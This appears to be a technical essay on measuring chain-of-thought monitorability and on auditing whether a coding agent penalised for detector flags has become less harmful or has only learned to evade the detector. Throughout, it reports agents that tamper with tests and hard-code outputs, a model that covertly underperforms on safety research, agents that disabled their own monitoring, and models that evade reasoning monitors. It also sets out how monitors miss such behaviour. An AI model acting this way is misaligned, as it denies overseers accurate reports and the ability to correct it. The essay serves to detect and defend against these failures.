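| Candidate | Harmful episodes | Recall of the reasoning monitor | Harmful episodes flagged |
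|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 90% | 180 |
| B | 150 | 90% | 135 |
| C | 200 | 50% | 100 |

It would release C, which does more harm than B but shows less of it in its reasoning. OpenAI makes a related decision during training. According to its *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks misalignment flags throughout reinforcement learning and uses them in deciding whether to continue or change a run.

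A single choice of this kind exerts little selection pressure. When a company picks one of eight candidates, its pick is at most eight times as likely to have a given trait as a random candidate, so a 1% chance of hidden reasoning becomes at most 8%. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, makes thousands of such selections. The danger also grows if each generation of models starts from the previous winner or learns from its text. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers also consider measures of monitorability when they choose a model, and a good measure would expose C in the example.

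### How to measure monitorability

Guan and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's actions, so it depends on both the agent and the monitor. For example, an agent that reasons honestly in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that can't read French. Under this definition, the written reasoning doesn't have to be a complete or faithful record of the model's computation.

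To score a monitor, they multiply its recall by its true negative rate, the share of negative cases that it correctly leaves unflagged:

**g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate**

The company's detector scores 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.89, and a coin flip scores 0.25. Precision would be a poor metric for comparing models because it also depends on how common the misbehaviour is.

Knowing the right answer is hard, so they use three kinds of test to get it. *Outcome-property tests* use tasks where the result reveals the right answer. If a coding task is impossible and its tests pass anyway, the agent must have cheated, and the monitor should flag it. Of the three kinds, this is the closest to the running example.

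*Process tests* use problems that can be solved in only a few ways. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, given how far it travels and how long it lives on average. Experts listed three routes to the answer, each using particular principles of relativity. If the model gets the answer right, the monitor should find one of those routes in the reasoning. A wrong answer doesn't show that the model used none of them, since it may have made an arithmetic mistake, so these tests measure only recall.

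*Intervention tests* change something in the prompt and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the agent. Suppose a model guesses among four answers and picks D 25% of the time. With a hint that the answer is D, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks D in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85% of cases. The hint accounts for 0.80/0.85, or 94%, of those answers, but an evaluator who sees only the two rates cannot know that. The evaluator can be sure only of the minimum share, assuming that the hint never makes D less likely:

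**(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 = 71%**

A monitor that attributes at least 71% of the D answers to the hint gets full marks for recall. One that attributes 50% gets 0.50/0.71, or about 0.7. The rule is lenient here because a monitor with full marks could miss a quarter of the answers the hint caused. Guan and colleagues therefore recommend questions where the model rarely gives the hinted answer unprompted. They also tell the monitor that the hint was present in both versions, so that it has to judge from the agent's behaviour.

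This kind of test becomes unreliable when the intervention has almost no effect. During one training run, a test of deliberate underperformance showed falling monitorability, but the behaviour had nearly disappeared, so noise dominated the score. Guan and colleagues added a filter to reduce this problem when they released most of the datasets in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026).

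### The results in 2025

The first results were encouraging. A monitor given only the reasoning did much better than one given only the actions and final answers, and one given all three usually did best. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. In two large reinforcement learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, monitorability rose early and then stayed roughly level, except for a considerable dip midway through the Codex Max run. Guan and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at that scale, but two runs are little evidence. The monitors were also all OpenAI models, which may be better at interpreting reasoning from other OpenAI models.

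OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match the performance of a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls this tradeoff a *monitorability tax*. Developers can also ask the agent a follow-up question, such as whether it did anything "sketchy", and give the monitor the reasoning that precedes its reply. This helped more than giving the monitor only the reply. To avoid paying for extra text it doesn't need, a company could ask follow-up questions only in episodes where the monitor's score is near the threshold.

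### How well models can control their reasoning

A model that can control how it writes its reasoning could hide a plan even if no training had taught it to. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues measured this ability, which they call *controllability*, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*. They gave models ordinary problems with instructions about the reasoning, such as writing it only in lower case or avoiding a certain word. A model's score is the share of cases in which its reasoning follows the instructions.

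OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks to measure how well they could follow instructions about their written reasoning. No current frontier model scored above 15.4%, and the lowest score was 0.1%. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them they were being monitored raised the scores only slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. In one small open model, control fell more than tenfold over a training run on mathematics.

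One of the researchers added that an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had high controllability, and guessed that its developer might have put pressure on its reasoning. It also had the least monitorable reasoning of the models Guan and colleagues compared. Both results fit the guess, but they concern only one model, and nobody outside its developer can check how it was trained.

Following an instruction to write in lower case is also very different from concealing a plan. The test could overestimate the risk, because a model that can control simple formatting may still be unable to hide a long calculation. It could also underestimate the risk if a model finds it easier to leave out an incriminating thought than to avoid capital letters.

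### The decline in 2026

Written reasoning became harder to monitor with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported that safety researchers think the model does less of its reasoning in visible text. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, drawing on OpenAI's system card, reports that Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at solving problems without written reasoning and at controlling the reasoning it does write, so monitoring its chain of thought is substantially less effective. According to the commentary, OpenAI attributed this to greater capability and ruled out both direct pressure on the reasoning and changes in the model's architecture.

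*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), a later OpenAI paper, complicates the explanation. It treats controllability and the ability to solve problems without written reasoning as imperfect proxies for monitorability. Models that predicted text better after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing, as were models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. Pachocki and colleagues expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

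The study does not contradict OpenAI's earlier statement, because some architectural changes can matter in general without having mattered for Astra. But capability is clearly not the only cause, and developers choose the other causes. The result for reinforcement learning also differs from the March result, in which more reinforcement learning was associated with less control. The March result came from a small model trained on mathematics, and it now seems unsafe to assume it holds for larger models with more varied training.

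Neither proxy shows that a model will evade a monitor. Inc. Russia's account of the study reports that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evasion. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades reasoning monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some direct tests of evasion.

Written reasoning has also failed to reveal problems in ordinary work. OpenAI's researchers noticed that Astra added needless steps and abandoned working solutions when its task was safety research. In a matched test, which Mowshowitz describes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, it completed about 10% of the hidden grading items when the prompt presented the task as safety research and about 16% when the prompt presented it as capabilities work. In most of the original sessions, the reasoning contained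 no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour. OpenAI's Marcus Williams thinks the model may have found the tasks dubious without wanting to refuse them, and says there is no evidence that it was acting strategically.

Written reasoning can even make a monitor worse. Exame describes a simulated security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The reasoning may have offered plausible excuses, or models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI has not published the number of records or explained the result, so it's unclear how widely the result applies. It is the reverse of the 2025 findings, in which access to the reasoning helped.

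At those rates, a monitor of the coding agent would miss 38 of the 200 harmful episodes if it saw only the actions and 102 if it also saw the reasoning. The company can run both versions and flag an episode when either raises an alarm. It would then miss at most 38 but have more false alarms.

AISI's summary of the year, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), similarly finds from tests of frontier models before their release that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. The company should therefore treat a reasoning monitor's recall as specific to one model version and measure it again after every change to the agent.

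### Leaving reasoning alone or rewarding informative reasoning

The cautious response is to avoid applying optimization pressure directly to reasoning, as OpenAI has committed to doing. A company that builds on someone else's model may not know whether its supplier made the same choice. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* found that many developers of openly available models don't disclose whether they apply such pressure.

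A drawback of the policy is that it rules out any training that would improve the reasoning itself. Korbak and colleagues think it is plausible, though far from clear, that supervising the reasoning could make models much safer. They would accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a dramatic gain in alignment.

The opposite policy is to train agents to write reasoning that tells a monitor more. Information theory offers a way to define this. Let B be 1 if the agent tampers and 0 if not, and let Z be its reasoning. The *mutual information* between them is

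**I(B; Z) = H(B) − H(B | Z)**

where H(B) is the uncertainty about B before reading the reasoning and H(B | Z) is what remains afterwards. With tampering in 2% of episodes, H(B) is 0.141 bits. If the company's detector read only the reasoning, its flags would remove 0.095 bits, or about two thirds of the uncertainty, so the reasoning would have to contain at least that much information. If I(B; Z) were zero, no monitor that read only the reasoning could do better than guess. A high value is no guarantee, however, because the monitor also has to understand the text.

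Nobody can compute this quantity exactly for a large model, but a monitor's predictions give a lower bound. If q(B | Z) is the probability that the monitor assigns to what the agent actually did, then

**I(B; Z) ≥ H(B) + E[log q(B | Z)]**

A developer could add log q to the reward, which would pay the agent when the monitor judges it correctly. An ordinary penalty pays it for looking innocent. Suppose the monitor gives a 90% probability of tampering after revealing reasoning and 10% after bland reasoning:

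| Behaviour | Penalty equal to the monitor's score | Reward for informative reasoning (natural log of q) |
|---|---|---|
| Tampers, with revealing reasoning | −0.9 | −0.11 |
| Tampers, with bland reasoning | −0.1 | −2.30 |
| Works honestly, with bland reasoning | −0.1 | −0.11 |

Under the penalty, an agent that tampers gains 0.8 by hiding its plan. Under the reward for informative reasoning, it loses about 2.2 by hiding it. But this reward is the same for openly announced tampering as for honest work, so the company still needs another way to stop the agent from benefiting from tampering. If the company penalised the agent whenever the monitor flagged it, the incentive to hide would return. Hidden tests avoid this problem because their results don't depend on the agent's written reasoning.

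The scheme also assumes that the company knows what the agent did. If hidden tests miss a case of tampering, the company labels it "honest", and the agent receives a reward of −2.30 for revealing reasoning and −0.11 for bland reasoning. This reward trains the agent to conceal the tampering that the company cannot find in any other way. An agent could also learn to reliably confess to the kinds of tampering that the company labels without becoming more open about the rest.

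Leaving the reasoning ungraded is the better default for the company, because it can base penalties on hidden tests and the agent's actions. The case for this weakens if the reasoning becomes uninformative anyway, since there is then less to protect. The company could then try the reward for informative reasoning on a copy of the agent. It should leave one kind of tampering, such as hard-coded outputs, out of the reward and check whether the reasoning still reveals it.

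## Counting the harm that the detector no longer flags

Suppose the company adds a penalty for flags to the agent's training, and weekly flags then fall from 278 to fewer than 120. Reviewers read every flagged episode and find 18 in which the agent cheated. Two very different agents could have produced that record:

| | Harm has fallen | The agent evades the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful episodes | 20 | 200 |
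| Of these, flagged | 18 | 18 |
| False alarms | 100 | 98 |
| Total flags | 118 | 116 |
| Precision | 15.3% | 15.5% |
| Recall | 90% | 9% |
| Unflagged episodes | 9,882 | 9,884 |
| Harmful episodes among them | 2 (0.02%) | 182 (1.84%) |

The company can't tell from the flags which agent it has. A weekly count of about 117 flags varies by about 11 by chance, so a difference of two doesn't distinguish the agents. The detector works as well as ever in the first case, but precision has dropped from 65% to 15% in both, so the drop alone doesn't show that the detector is failing. Letting some flagged episodes continue wouldn't help either, because each agent has 18 harmful episodes among those flagged. The agents differ in their unflagged episodes, of which about one in 4,900 is harmful in the first case and one in 54 in the second.

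### Checking that the detector scored every episode

The company should check that the detector scored every episode before starting the audit, because the audit can also miss harm in episodes the detector never scored. Suppose the detector scored only 9,700 of the 10,000 episodes, and 180 of the 200 harmful ones were among the 300 it never received. It would flag 18 of the other 20 harmful episodes and 97 harmless ones, 115 in all. If the auditors then drew their sample from the detector's own logs, they would find harm in about 0.02% of unflagged episodes and conclude that the penalty had worked.

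If episodes went missing at random, the missing 3% would be unlikely to contain so much harm. But data can go missing for reasons connected to the harm. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether air-pollution monitors in the United States stopped sampling more often on days when local governments had issued pollution alerts. One monitor in Jersey City sampled 33% less on those days. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas.

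An agent that writes and runs software can also open such a gap itself. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing engineering work inside the company had weakened or removed monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). In several cases, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, an agent launched new software with monitoring turned off, so the agent was still monitored but the software was not. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether its models misunderstand why monitoring matters or have a particular tendency to avoid it. Either way, unmonitored work adds nothing to the flag count. OpenAI plans to require a documented safety case for the monitoring of each category of workload, and to automatically shut down any that fall short.

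Other gaps come from the supplier. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page for developers who build on its models, states that the system covers requests made through the Responses interface but not through Chat Completions. If a company that relied on this system moved its agent from the first interface to the second, its flags would fall to zero. According to the page, the alerts are also not a complete audit history, so a developer can't use them to work out what was covered.

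To check coverage, the company needs a list of episodes from a source that the agent cannot edit, such as the billing records for its computing time. It can then match each episode to a score. Comparing totals isn't enough, because duplicate scores can offset missing ones. Programs that the agent starts need their own entries on the list. The company should also submit a few episodes that the detector is known to flag and confirm that the alerts reach a person. Auditors should separately read a sample of any episodes that have no score.

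### Auditing unflagged episodes at random

Once the company knows its list is complete, it can draw unflagged episodes at random and check whether the code in each one works by writing new tests for the task and having someone read the patch.

Let r be the share of unflagged episodes that are harmful, and a the share of harmful episodes that the auditor recognises. Each audit finds harm with probability ra, so the chance that n audits all come back clean is (1 − ra)ⁿ. To push that chance below 5%, the company needs

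**n > ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ra)**

Under evasion, r is 1.84%. The formula gives 162 audits for a perfect auditor and 202 for one that catches 80% of harm. If the agent is evading the detector, the company will usually find a harmful episode much sooner, since a perfect auditor would find the first one after 54 audits on average.

The probability that harm has fallen after a clean result depends partly on how likely evasion seemed beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%. If the company had put the probability of evasion at 50%, 162 clean audits would lower it to about 5%. If the company had put it at 90%, perhaps because it knew that its detector missed most hard-coded outputs, the probability of evasion would still be almost a third after the same audits.

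The 162 audits also address only the case where all the harm remains. Suppose harm had fallen to 60 episodes, of which the detector flagged 18. The other 42 would be 0.42% of the unflagged episodes, and it would take 704 clean audits to rule that out at the same level. It is more useful to ask what rate a clean audit does rule out. For small rates, ln(1 − ra) is close to −ra, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so with 95% confidence

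**r < 3 / (na)**

With a perfect auditor, this is the *rule of three* used in drug trials. If none of n patients suffers a side effect, its true rate is probably below 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a version for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

In the silent week, 0.2% of unflagged episodes were harmful. To show that the rate is no higher now, the company needs to audit about 1,500 unflagged episodes and find no harm, or almost 1,900 if the auditor catches 80% of harm. At 20 minutes each, 1,500 audits take 500 hours, while 202 audits take 67 hours.

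Even then, the audit may find harm when the true rate is low. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller in which finding no liver problems among 1,250 patients would have put their rate below 2.4 per 1,000. The planners expected about 16 patients to have liver problems anyway, so they added a comparison group. Similarly, if only two harmful episodes remain among the company's 9,882, a random 1,500 will include at least one of them 28% of the time. If the audit finds one harmful episode, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the company would need to audit nearly 2,400 episodes to stay below 0.2%. It should decide in advance whether to extend the audit this way, because auditing until the result looks good would bias the result.

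The same arithmetic applies to GPT-6 Astra. In 54,218 matched tasks, OpenAI counted 34 flags at severity 3 or above for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra had also misbehaved 73 times and the monitor had missed the difference, 39 cases would be hidden among some 54,200 unflagged tasks, a rate of 0.07%. To rule that out, even a perfect auditor would have to check about 4,200 unflagged tasks and find no misbehavior.

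A bound applies only to the conditions in which the sample was collected. In a simulated research task that Apollo Research ran for OpenAI, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do. By the rule of three, the rate under that prompt is below 0.015%. Without the explanation, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, more than ten times that bound. If the company takes on a new kind of customer after its audit, it has to audit that work separately.

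### How good the auditor is

A language model can do much of the reading. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a model caught 81.5% of unsafe runs in a set of test tasks but also flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. In 202 audits, such a model would flag about 26 episodes if agents were evading the detector and 24 if harm had fallen. Those counts are too close to tell the two cases apart, so a person has to read the flagged episodes before the company can call an audit clean. Reading only those episodes is still far less work than reading all 202.

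The study also tried a cheaper auditor, in which simple rules decided which actions the language model should examine. This version caught 37% of unsafe runs before tuning. After tuning, it caught 72.8% and used less than a third of the text that the full version used. By the formula above, it would need 222 clean audits instead of 199, but because each audit uses less text, it would still give better assurance for the same money. This assumes that what it misses is unrelated to what the agent has learned to do, so rules that look for edits to test files would be a poor choice here.

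Auditors may also do worse on real episodes than on the examples used to test them. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) planted rule violations in records of agents' work and asked language models to find them. In trading tasks, one model found 93% of one kind of violation when the record contained no other fault, but only 30% when it contained a second. Another model's rate fell from 78% to 32%. At a recall of 30%, the company would need 541 clean audits instead of 162. It can avoid most of this loss by reading the whole episode whenever the model reports any fault, because a model that reports the wrong fault has still flagged the right record.

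The company can estimate a by adding known harmful episodes to the sample without telling the auditors. If they catch 40 of 50, the 95% interval for a is about 67% to 89%, and at the lower end the number of audits rises from 202 to 242. The estimate is probably too high, because the planted episodes would come from the agent's earlier behaviour, and tampering that it learned in order to get past a detector may also be harder for auditors to spot.

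### Why the audits should be unpredictable

If people know when an inspection will come, they can behave differently on that day. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, documented this for air pollution in the United States, where many official monitors measure fine particles only every sixth day. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the schedule a year ahead, and counties that exceed the legal limits face costly restrictions. Zou studied data from 2001 to 2013 for 1,193 such monitoring sites in 563 counties. To measure pollution on the five unmonitored days as well, he used satellite data, which play no part in enforcement.

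Pollution was on average 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. The gap exceeded 7% after months in which a county's pollution had been above the annual limit, and there was no gap when its air had been well within the limit. Zou also found no gap around sites that measured every day. At 490 sites that closed, a gap of about 2.1% disappeared after closure, mainly because pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored. The official readings had apparently come from unusually clean days. Local governments probably contributed to this, since cities were about 10% more likely to start a public pollution warning on a monitored day.

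More than 800 other sites measured hazardous pollutants on mostly the same schedule, but no legal limit applied to their readings. Zou found no gap there either. This supports keeping a held-out detector that triggers no interventions.

Random audits serve the same purpose for the company as the satellite did for the agency's monitoring. The agency chose a fixed cycle because random monitoring would have cost more to administer, but the company can select episodes at random at no cost. It should select them after they end, so that the agent cannot tell during an episode whether it will be audited. The size of the gap near the legal limit also suggests that the company should concentrate its audits on tasks that the coding agent cannot solve honestly.

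The comparison is limited because county officials could predict from the calendar when readings would be taken and knew the consequences of a bad one, whereas an agent with fixed weights cannot adapt to audits if it cannot tell which episodes the company will audit. Training on audit results could still change the agent's behavior, so the company should keep those results out of the reward, at least for the kinds of harm that the audit is supposed to count.

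### Sampling for rare harm

Random audits need large samples when harm is rare. If 20 of about 9,880 unflagged episodes are harmful, a random sample of 500 misses all of them 35% of the time. *Stratified sampling* means dividing the episodes into groups and auditing a larger share of the episodes in groups where harm seems more likely.

Suppose the company can pick out 1,000 risky episodes, for example those on tasks that earlier versions of the agent failed, and that 16 of the 20 harmful episodes are among them. It audits 400 of the 1,000 and 100 of the remaining 8,880. With the same 500 audits and a perfect auditor, the chance of finding no harmful episodes falls from 35% to less than 0.1%. To estimate the total, the company weights each harmful episode it finds by the number of episodes it represents, as it does for flagged episodes that it lets continue. Each one found in the risky group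 counts as 2.5 episodes, and each one found in the other group counts as about 89.

Stratified sampling is better at finding harm where the company expects it, but a clean result from it proves less. If all 500 audits come back clean, the 100 from the larger group still leave room for about 260 harmful episodes there. A simple random sample of 500 with no findings would limit the total to about 60. After penalty training, harm may well have moved into episodes that look unremarkable. The company should therefore define its groups by features that the agent can't easily change, such as task difficulty, instead of by the penalised detector's score. It should also keep a reasonably large sample of everything else.

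Weighting is also the better way to test detectors for rare harm. A test set usually contains a much higher share of harmful examples than real traffic. Researchers can discard most of them to match the real rate, or keep them all and give each one less weight. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) used both methods on a detector of hijacked agents. At a harm rate of 2%, discarding examples produced a confidence interval 2.46 times as wide as weighting did, roughly what one would expect from a sixth of the data.

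### Comparing what two detectors find

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This method, *capture–recapture*, also works with two detectors. Let N be the true number of harmful episodes. The first detector finds n₁ of them, the second finds n₂, and m is the number that both find. If the second detector is equally good at catching episodes that the first one caught and episodes that it missed, its recall on the first detector's finds (m/n₁) should match its recall on all harmful episodes (n₂/N). Therefore

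**N = n₁ × n₂ / m**

The company doesn't need to know the recall of either detector. Suppose the second one has a recall of 80%, independent of the first:

| | Harm has fallen | Evasion, independent misses | Evasion, shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number of harmful episodes | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Found by the first detector | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Found by the second detector | 16 | 160 | 30 |
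| Found by both | 14.4 | 14.4 | 15 |
| Estimate | 20 | 200 | 36 |

The overlap of 14.4 is an average, and in a real week it would be a whole number. An overlap of 12 or 16 would give an estimate of 240 or 180 under evasion, and either estimate is precise enough to distinguish 200 from 20.

In the last column, the second detector catches 15 of the 18 episodes that the first one found (83%) but only 15 of the 182 that the first one missed (8%), because the two share most of their blind spots. The formula applies the 83% catch rate to all episodes and gives an estimated total of 36, so the company would believe that harm had fallen by more than four fifths when it hadn't fallen at all.

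We should expect shared misses after penalty training, given how the unused judges fared in Wong and colleagues' experiments. If the first detector reads the agent's actions, the company can reduce these shared misses by choosing a second that works from different evidence, such as whether the code passes new tests. But two detectors that specialise in different kinds of harm make the estimate too high. If they found 18 and 160 cases with only 9 in common, the estimate would be 320.

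The count of different harmful episodes found is more reliable than the estimated total. In the shared-misses case, reviewers have confirmed 18 + 30 − 15 = 33, which rules out a total of 20. A random audit can then test the estimate of how many remain to be found. If there were only 36 harmful episodes, the 202 audits described earlier would most likely find none, but if there were 200, they would find about three. An audit acts as a second detector that is guaranteed to be independent, because it selects episodes at random.

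Capture–recapture also takes more review work than the formula suggests, because the formula counts only confirmed harm. The detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* had a respectable AUC of 0.879, but with its threshold set for about 80% recall and a harm rate of 2%, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every real case. To confirm 160 harmful episodes, the company's reviewers would have to go through about 1,950 false alarms, more than the whole audit of 1,500. False alarms were also over three times as common among harmless runs that resembled attacks as among ordinary ones (38.7% against 11.8%), so the reviewers would see many of the hardest cases to judge. With a second detector like this one, the random audit is the better place to start.

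### Harm that no auditor recognises and harm that appears late

All these sample sizes depend on a, the share of harm that the auditor recognises. For a kind of harm that nobody recognises, a is zero, so clean audits provide no evidence about it, however many there are. Capture–recapture also fails for this kind of harm, because the reviewers would dismiss the second detector's finds as false alarms. When a study reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the methods for detecting them were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long.

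Suppose the agent starts writing code that passes every test but leaks customer data into a log file. An auditor who checks only for tampered tests and wrong outputs would miss the leak. The company can have some auditors read without a checklist and report anything odd. It can also compare the agent's unflagged work with similar work by people, using outcomes that need no definition of harm, such as how often engineers later undo a patch. A higher rate for the agent would show that there is a problem, even if no one has identified it yet.

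OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on those failures. The coding company could go further and apply each new definition of harm to the episodes it has already audited, if it kept the files.

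Those old audits can also give an upper limit on the rate of a harm that first comes to light through a complaint. Drug regulators face the same problem when a side effect appears only after a medicine goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that their guidance is to apply the rule of three to the patients in the earlier trials and not to calculate a frequency from spontaneous reports. Complaints give no reliable rate because nobody knows how many people were affected and stayed silent. If the company rereads 1,500 audited episodes and finds no leaks, leaks probably occurred in fewer than 0.2% of episodes at the time. The drug guidance can make a rare side effect look more common than it is, and the company's limit can overstate leaks in the same way, since 0.2% is only the highest rate that the audits allow.

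Some harm is easy to recognise but takes time to appear. A patch with hard-coded outputs may work for months after the episode, until a customer enters something new. An audit that relies on reported failures misses whatever has not yet failed, which lowers a just as a careless auditor would. If 60% of the harm has surfaced by the time of the audit and the auditor catches 80% of that, a is 48%, and the number of audits rises from 162 to 338.

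Delayed discovery also makes recent weeks look better than old ones. Suppose the agent causes 200 harmful episodes every week, and customers discover 30% of them within a month and 80% within three months. A week that ended a month ago then has 60 known cases, and one that ended three months ago has 160. Harm appears to be falling steeply even though nothing has changed. The company should record harm under the week in which the agent did the work and compare weeks at the same age, for example by counting the cases known after 30 days. If it introduced the penalty a month ago, it can compare only the first 30 days, and it must wait another two months to learn whether the slower failures have declined too.

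## Testing whether the agent has changed or only its visible signs

A random audit counts harm directly, but it takes hundreds of careful readings and misses any harm the auditors don't recognise. The company can get more evidence by comparing conditions in which an agent that does less harm should produce different results from one that only evades the detector. None of these comparisons is decisive, because an evasive agent can sometimes produce the same results as a harmless one.

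The two agents from the previous section receive almost the same number of flags, although one causes 20 harmful episodes a week and the other causes 200.

### A held-out detector of a different kind

A held-out detector triggers nothing and never affects training, so the agent gains no reward by lowering its score. If harm has fallen, both detectors should raise fewer flags. If the agent has learned to evade the working detector, the held-out one should raise about as many as before. Suppose the held-out detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%:

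| | Working detector's flags | Held-out detector's flags |
|---|---|---|
| Silent week | 278 | 258 |
| Harm has fallen | 118 | 116 |
| Evasion, independent misses | 116 | 258 |
| Evasion, shared misses | 116 | 128 |

The difference between 116 and 258 is clear without reviewing any flags. But 128 is too close to 116 to tell apart, so a held-out detector that shares the working detector's blind spots would wrongly suggest that harm had fallen. The two detectors should therefore work from different evidence, as in capture–recapture.

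The held-out detector loses its independence if the company uses its flags to choose between training runs. Its scores can also change because the transcripts look different. When Quan and colleagues removed the reasoning from the transcripts, one detector's AUC rose from 0.779 to 0.849 and another's fell from 0.977 to 0.950. If the agent starts writing less reasoning, or the company changes its log format, the held-out detector may flag more or fewer episodes even if harm hasn't changed. The company can check for a format effect by converting the silent week's episodes to the new format and rescoring them.

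### The working detector's AUC over training

The company can also track how well the working detector ranks the agent's current behaviour. At each checkpoint, it runs the agent on the same set of tasks, labels the results with hidden tests and calculates the AUC. If the AUC falls towards 0.5, the detector has become worse at telling harmful work from harmless work.

A drop in the detector's AUC after training doesn't always mean the agent has learned to evade it. Suppose the AUC is 0.99 for test edits and 0.60 for hard-coded outputs. With 180 episodes of test edits and 20 of hard-coded outputs, the overall AUC is 0.95. If training eliminates the test edits and changes nothing else, the number of harmful episodes falls by 90%, but the AUC drops to 0.60 because only the hard-coded outputs remain.

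The AUC can also stay high during evasion. If every harmful score falls from 0.9 to 0.45 while the harmless ones stay below 0.3, the ranking is still perfect, but a threshold of 0.5 flags none of the harmful cases. The company should therefore also track recall at the threshold, separately for each kind of harm.

Combining different tasks can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose half of harmless episodes and 90% of harmful ones are long, and the detector gives every long episode a higher score than every short one. Even if it guesses at random within each length group, its overall AUC is 0.70. For this reason, Quan and colleagues report an average AUC per data source alongside the combined AUC.

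The AUC estimate becomes less precise as harm becomes rarer. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.95 has a margin of error of about ±0.02 with 200 harmful episodes and about ±0.07 with 20.

### Shifts in the score distribution

The full distribution of scores needs no labels, so the company can check it every week. Here are four possible weeks with a threshold of 0.5:

| | Below 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
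|---|---|---|---|
| Silent week | 9,522 | 200 | 278 |
| Harm has fallen | 9,682 | 200 | 118 |
| Evasion, scores just under the threshold | 9,522 | 362 | 116 |
| Evasion, scores like those of honest work | 9,684 | 200 | 116 |

The extra 162 episodes in the third row are far more than chance would produce. But the last row is practically identical to the row for reduced harm. The absence of a pile-up below the threshold is therefore only weak evidence that the agent has changed, because it may have learned to disguise its tampering completely.

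A general-purpose test could miss the pile-up. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and with 10,000 episodes in each week, that gap must be about 1.9 percentage points for the test to detect a change. Moving 162 episodes creates a gap of only 1.6 points, so the company should decide in advance to watch the band below the threshold.

Checking for a pile-up of middling scores works best with a detector that rarely gives them. In Quan and colleagues' tests, the stronger models scored most clean examples near 0 and most reward hacking near 100, while GPT-5 Nano's scores were spread across the whole range, which would make a pile-up hard to see. Scores for honest work can also drift into the middle band, as happened with Cundy and Gleave's DPO model, so someone has to read a sample of those episodes.

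### Tasks that an honest agent must fail

Labelling is slow, except on impossible coding tasks like those mentioned earlier, where it is almost automatic because a pass shows cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created such tasks by altering the tests in two existing sets of coding problems. The "one-off" version changed one expected answer so that it contradicted the written specification. The "conflicting" version added a test that required a different answer for the same input. The instructions told the agent to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and stop if it found them wrong.

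Zhong and colleagues checked that neither the original correct patch nor an empty one could pass the tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs. They dropped the 8.8% of one-off tasks and 3.4% of conflicting ones that failed this check, leaving 349 tasks in each version.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off repair tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of one-off programming-contest problems. Some models mostly edited the tests. Others also wrote code that recognised the test inputs, counted how often the test had called it, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true. A detector of test edits would miss these other methods.

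The company could run 400 impossible tasks in a sandbox before and after it introduces the penalty:

| | Tasks passed | Passes flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Harm has fallen | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Evasion | 200 | 18 | 9% |

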